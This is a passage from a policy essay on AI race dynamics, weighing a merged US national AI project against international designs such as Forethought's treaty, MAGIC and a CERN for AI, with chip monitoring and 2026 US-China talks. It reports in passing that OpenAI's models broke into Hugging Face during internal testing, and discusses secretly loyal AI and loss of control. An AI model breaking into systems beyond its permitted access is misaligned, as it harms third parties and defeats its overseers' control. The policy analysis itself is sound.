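There are good reasons to doubt that the threat of sabotage would work like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but no single event marks the start of a bid for superintelligence, so a state would have to act on disputed evidence or risk acting too late. Sabotage may also only delay a project, which can keep copies of its weights and rebuild. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*.

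In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing are also reasons not to race. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might then attack, perhaps with cyberweapons or a limited strike that it hoped would not start a wider war. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways in which the United States could avoid this danger:

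- China doesn't realise what superintelligence means. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, because a project of that size needs vast amounts of power, chips and staff that spies can monitor.
- China thinks it can win, so it would rather race than attack. But then the race is close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

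Theft poses a similar dilemma. If China can steal the project's work, it keeps up, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Better security, the main benefit that Aschenbrenner expects from a merger, could therefore make war more likely.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely humans are to lose control of superintelligence, but they argue that the danger is greater if the first assumption is true. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. To give a decisive advantage, it would also have to improve so fast that rivals couldn't keep up, which would leave little time to make it safe.

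A rational state might build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it, because 10% is less than 20%. By the same reasoning, they should hold back if an agreement could cut the chance of China building it to below 10%.

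Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%.

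The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be at least 50% sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth less than 2, no amount of trust would be enough, and the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each races whatever the other does. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about the value of winning alone. Someone who thinks that the United States could win safely and that a Chinese victory would end freedom everywhere might put that value much higher than 2.

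Aschenbrenner objects that an agreement on restraint would be unstable. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, one secret project could overturn the agreement. Katzke and Futerman answer that chips and power use would reveal a secret Chinese project just as they would reveal a secret American one. This is convincing as long as superintelligence needs gigantic data centres, but Rendall and colleagues point out that better algorithms may eventually let people build it with ordinary hardware.

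The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is also weaker if states are unsure about the two assumptions. A government that sees a one in five chance that superintelligence would be decisive may support a national project as insurance. Its rival might share that estimate and consider it too low to justify a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would start such a war, and think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that leaders could change their minds if a rival's AI progress visibly accelerated.

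Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win, which may be the most dangerous time to do it. A government that learns it is about to lose permanently has the most to gain from a last attempt at sabotage, and Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, Brakel (2024) argues that cooperation with China would serve American interests better than confrontation. Offering a deal before either side is sure of winning would at least give both a reason to accept.

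### Power in fewer hands

A single project could reduce racing, but Hadshar and Davidson describe three ways it would concentrate power more than several companies would. It would hold resources that separate companies now divide, and no competitor could expose its abuses. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, so each would be less able to check the other.

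In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize control of the country. They might give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public but followed the group's orders when it mattered. Outside experts would be unlikely to discover this if the project employed most of the people who knew how to look for it.

Aschenbrenner also fears a coup, but by the companies. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that special arrangements for governing AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". Americans already trust elected governments with nuclear weapons, and they rely on courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders rather than on private companies with their own arsenals.

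This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to one company, but Aschenbrenner himself points out a weakness in the comparison with the army in another chapter. He warns that a dictator with superintelligence could use robotic soldiers and police who never disobey. A president or general could do the same. Officers who refuse illegal orders protect a democracy only while leaders need officers, and a project that replaced them with AI would remove that protection, whoever ran it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an AI would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and that a rushed and secret project would be a bad place to work out how to build one that does.

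Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because of this concentration of power. They expect little benefit from it, since China would probably speed up and regulation could limit the domestic race. But they have very low confidence in this view. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, below 10%, and say that many others put it higher. A reader who thinks the risk is 50%, and that a merger would cut it substantially, could accept the rest of their analysis and still conclude that centralising is net good. Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

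### One base model, many companies

Some of these drawbacks depend on how much the central project does. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that would only pretrain models and test them for safety. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would fine-tune them (train them further for particular uses) and compete to sell them. This would keep the expensive and most dangerous step in one place while still giving customers a choice of suppliers.

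The design would help most with access. It would be less effective against an abuse of power, because the project would still have the best model and could stop sharing it. A company has to sell its products to stay in business, but a government monopoly would share its models only as long as its leaders chose to or a court made them.

A single national project might also fail to end the race, because companies could compete to push the same base model as far as possible through fine-tuning. To prevent that, the project would have to test the companies' fine-tuned versions as well as its own model. It would also have to choose between giving each company a copy of the weights, which would again give thieves several targets, and keeping the weights and letting companies train on its computers, where it could see and control everything they did.

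Hadshar and Davidson also suggest ways to get some of the same benefits without a central project. A public body could approve each training run that would produce a significantly more capable model, so that all the companies would follow a common rule. The government could also make the leader sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips, of its best one. If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, no competitor would be more than about a year behind. That would prevent a domestic monopoly, but it would also create more close rivals and more places to steal from.

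### Whether a merger is coming anyway

Aschenbrenner thinks that a government project is inevitable and that starting it early would make it better. If he is right, arguing about whether to centralise is less useful than designing the project well. Hadshar and Davidson agree that the project should start early if it is inevitable, but they don't accept that it is.

Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. The government will want to be closely involved for national security reasons, but it can contract with several companies, as it does with aircraft makers. One developer could also pull far ahead once AI automates its research. Hadshar and Davidson take this seriously, but they think outside oversight and rules on sharing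 could prevent it.

Events up to December 2026 give Aschenbrenner's forecast mixed support. He expected officials to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after AI hacked important systems on its own. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was at least a mild version of that, and the White House became more involved. But it responded with a voluntary accord and a coordinating body, and left the companies separate. His deadline for the merger is 2028, so he could still be right about the date. A more serious incident, or proof that China had stolen a frontier model, would better test his claim that fear will lead to a single project.

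## Proposals for a project shared by several states

A merger of American companies would still leave a Chinese rival to beat. If the United States and China built AGI in a joint project instead, neither would need to be ahead of the other to take the time to be careful. Each would own part of whatever the project achieved and could see how far the work had progressed.

How much this helps depends on who joins. In the public case of the 2013 model, a leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by its rival's enmity. Suppose an American project is 0.5 ahead of a Chinese one with an enmity of 0.5, so it can choose full safety. The United States then pools resources with its allies, and the lead grows to 0.7. But China now faces an alliance built to beat it, and its enmity rises to 1. The larger project can afford a safety of only 0.7. (The numbers are invented.)

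A coalition that leaves out one great power may therefore only shift the race from companies to blocs. China already has possible partners for its own bloc. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

### Three designs

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. Its author tentatively considers such a project desirable and feasible, but has become more hesitant since writing it and expects many of the details to be wrong.

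The treaty would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could buy shares later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

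From a shared project, the United States would get foreign talent, first claim on the best chips and help with the costs. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines if it went ahead alone. They would join because they might otherwise have no say over AGI.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a stricter arrangement in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that GPT-4 had probably already exceeded about twentyfold. The United States and China could lead the founding coalition, and any country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address whether this is politically feasible.

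A "CERN for AI" takes its name from the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Politicians use the phrase loosely. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, applied it to a plan for very large public-private data centres, which would pool chips but not create one joint project. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a more detailed plan for a mainly European laboratory that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI.

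| | Forethought | MAGIC | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Nine founders led by the United States; others may buy in | Any country that accepts the ban, ideally including the United States and China | European countries and close partners |
| Who votes | Members in proportion to their shares, with 52% for the United States | Not specified | Member states, through a governing board |
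| Who holds the chips and the model | Half the chips in the United States and half in other founding countries; founders each hold part of the encrypted weights | One isolated site in a neutral country, such as Singapore | The laboratory |
| Work outside the project | Needs permission above 10²⁷ operations | Illegal above 10²⁴ operations | Continues |

The last row matters most for the race. A CERN for AI would add a competitor, because OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would all keep developing AI. It might still make the race safer if it were careful and shared its gains, like the public project that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider.

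### What 52% of the votes would buy

Under Forethought's treaty, the United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to countries and companies. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes.

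The American share of 52% is below the two thirds needed for major decisions, but companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% open to them, and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone too. Forethought's summary of the design includes a further condition that two thirds of the founding members must agree, so the United States would have to win over at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty omits this condition, and restoring it would help the project restrain the United States.

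China would have little say under either version. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defends a coalition of democracies because the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice if AGI quickly led to superintelligence. The coalition's members could then stop any one government from turning the project into a dictatorship, which partly answers the objection that a single national project concentrates power. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

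That may be a good reason to keep authoritarian governments from controlling the project, but exclusion would frighten them just as much. Forethought accepts that excluded countries might steal the weights, cut corners on safety or attack data centres. Its proposal would offer countries outside the project a share of the profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty, as long as they didn't attack members or train large models without permission.

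The proposal would give China only about 0.9% of the shares, because half of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing is divided equally among them and half by population. If that counts as a stake in the winner's prize, it would lower China's enmity from 1 to 0.99. Buying all the shares on sale would bring its stake to about 24%, but a government that feared for its survival might not care much about dividends. The promise about sovereignty would matter more to China, if China could believe it.

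### Intelsat

Forethought models its treaty on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues for this choice on the grounds that AGI would mostly have commercial uses, whereas CERN is scientific and the Manhattan Project was military.

Comsat, a private company the American government had set up, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years. It began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of partners holding another 12.5%. The members treated these terms as temporary and negotiated permanent ones that took effect in 1973. Each country's share of the votes then depended on how much it used the satellites, and the American share fell to roughly a quarter in the 1980s. Weighted voting let the United States join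 without giving up control at the start, and gave its partners a peaceful way to gain influence.

Forethought copies the temporary terms but does not tie votes to use. It would fix each country's votes, because after AGI a country might be able to multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and outvote everyone else. The American majority would therefore last until members agreed on new terms. They would have to do so within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, but by then the United States might no longer need its partners.

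The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat during the Cold War. Its light international telephone traffic would have given it few votes, and in 1971 it set up a rival network, Intersputnik, with its allies. The rival network did little harm because it didn't endanger Intelsat, but a second AGI project might endanger the first. Intelsat is therefore a poor guide to the most important problem, which is getting rival states to join a shared project.

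### CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. Each member has one vote, regardless of how much it pays. The founding convention rules out "work for military requirements" and requires CERN to publish its results. Soviet physicists worked with the laboratory during the Cold War.

CERN could be open because its discoveries had no quick military or commercial use, and nobody could copy its accelerator without spending a fortune. In AI research, a method for training better models has immediate commercial and military value, and a rival with enough chips can apply it within months. A CERN for AI that worked near the frontier would have to either publish its best findings, which would speed up everyone else, or keep them secret, which would make it much less like CERN.

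### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan of 1946 dealt with nuclear technology, which was as threatening as AGI might be, and it failed. It grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. This would have simplified inspection, because if no country could lawfully run such a plant, inspectors who found one would not need to work out what it was for.

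Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while its rival still had the bomb. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first, which would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but it never took effect. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so gentler terms might have failed too.

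An AI project would face the same problem of who gives something up first. The United States would want to keep its lead until it trusted the inspectors, and China would suspect that the inspections were a way to preserve that lead. AI may be easier in one respect, because China's best models are only months behind, so the partners could pool more nearly equal assets than in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. It is harder in another, because the authority could have guarded uranium, but nobody can guard an algorithm that thousands of engineers already know.

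### Catching a second, secret project

The best way to deal with cheating is to monitor chips. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that cloud companies already measure how much computing their customers use, and that advanced chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. Members would keep a register of chips and refuse to sell them to non-members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, with a separate agreement on secure chips.

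How well this works depends on the threshold. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁷ operations therefore takes 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 320,000 chips working for 90 days. Those chips would need several hundred megawatts of power, which is hard to hide. MAGIC's limit is a thousand times lower, so a violator would need only about 320 chips, which fit in an ordinary server room. (Newer chips reduce both numbers.)

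Better algorithms make the higher limit harder to enforce over time. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after five years a secret project could do with 10,000 chips what once took 320,000. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold as algorithms improved, but each reduction would add sites to inspect.

Inspectors would also need better tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals rely on meters built into chips, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and checks that protect trade secrets, none of which is yet good enough for governments to depend on. A register of sales would not catch every chip either, because a country with its own factories could leave some of their output off it. Trump said of China in November that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according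 to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### When a member leaves

Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal, but parts of its design would discourage members from leaving. Only members could buy frontier chips, and a country that left and then broke the training limit would lose all AI-related trade. Each founder would hold a piece of the encrypted model, so none could leave with a working copy.

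A method called secret sharing makes this possible. Suppose the key to the weights is the height at which a straight line crosses the left edge of a graph, and each country knows a different point on the line. One country can't work out the key alone, because lines of every slope pass through its point. Two countries that combine their points can draw the line and read off the key. With more complicated curves, the project could require six countries instead of two.

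This protects stored copies better than running ones. To use the model, the project has to decrypt it on its own machines, and half of those would be in the United States. If the United States wanted to leave the project, it could try to seize the machines on its territory. Forethought would therefore give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres, but admits that the United States might refuse. A milder version would let each founding country own some of the chips and destroy only those.

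None of this stops a departing member from using the ideas it has learned. Suppose a project is 24 months ahead of everyone outside it, and a member leaves that knows the methods but has no copy of the model. If that member needs nine months to catch up, the project's lead drops from 24 months to nine on the day the member leaves. MAGIC would limit this by giving most members no access to the most advanced research. Its scientists would know only their own part of the work, would face prison for revealing secrets and could not join similar projects afterwards. The threat of prison and the ban on similar work can deter a scientist acting alone, but not one whose own government has left the project and wants the help.

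North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. It kept the knowledge it had built up as a member. Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which a leader shares older findings with a laggard but never the newest ones, which avoids some of the danger of a partner leaving with what it has learned. A joint project can withhold its newest findings only by treating some partners as outsiders, and those partners would then have less reason to trust it.

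### Agreeing on how much safety is enough

Partners that trust each other's reports about the chips can still disagree about whether a model is safe. MAGIC, which has the strictest safety standard, would first build "provably safe" models that match existing abilities, and only then slowly make them more capable. If it could not prove that a model was safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

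Nobody knows how to give such a proof for today's models, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for the safer designs they have in mind. Members could wait decades, giving up large economic gains, and those that thought the danger was exaggerated would be tempted to leave. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) would leave the decision to world leaders and AI experts, who would have to agree.

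Forethought proposes that members vote on a general safety policy and on deploying a model, with a two-thirds majority required for each. This favours caution, because a minority with more than a third of the votes could block a release. But under the draft treaty, America's eight founding partners would together hold only 15% of the shares, too few to block a release on their own.

The treaty's list of major decisions does not include starting a training run. Unless the safety policy covered it, the United States could approve a run alone, and its partners would vote only on whether to deploy the finished model. Harm can occur before that vote, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

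Another option is to give the decision to people who don't own shares. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit large projects and could pause them. The institutes would have no stake in the profits, but each belongs to a government, and a government that wanted the project to go faster could appoint people who shared that view.

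### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No agreement between the United States and China so far involves building AI together. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they formally set up the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

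The two governments published nearly identical texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both planned another exchange no later than November. The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

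China and the United States also differ on what their AI talks are for. A Chinese spokesman, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, called them an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing it. Treasury Secretary Bessent described a narrower purpose in a November speech, saying the talks should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

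Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the incident channel still lacks a definition of an incident. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share. This is far less than a shared project would require, but it would give officials some practice at telling a rival about a failure.

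Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, the Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

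Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By late November, there was no public sign that the dialogue had held its own session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in the United States, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026).
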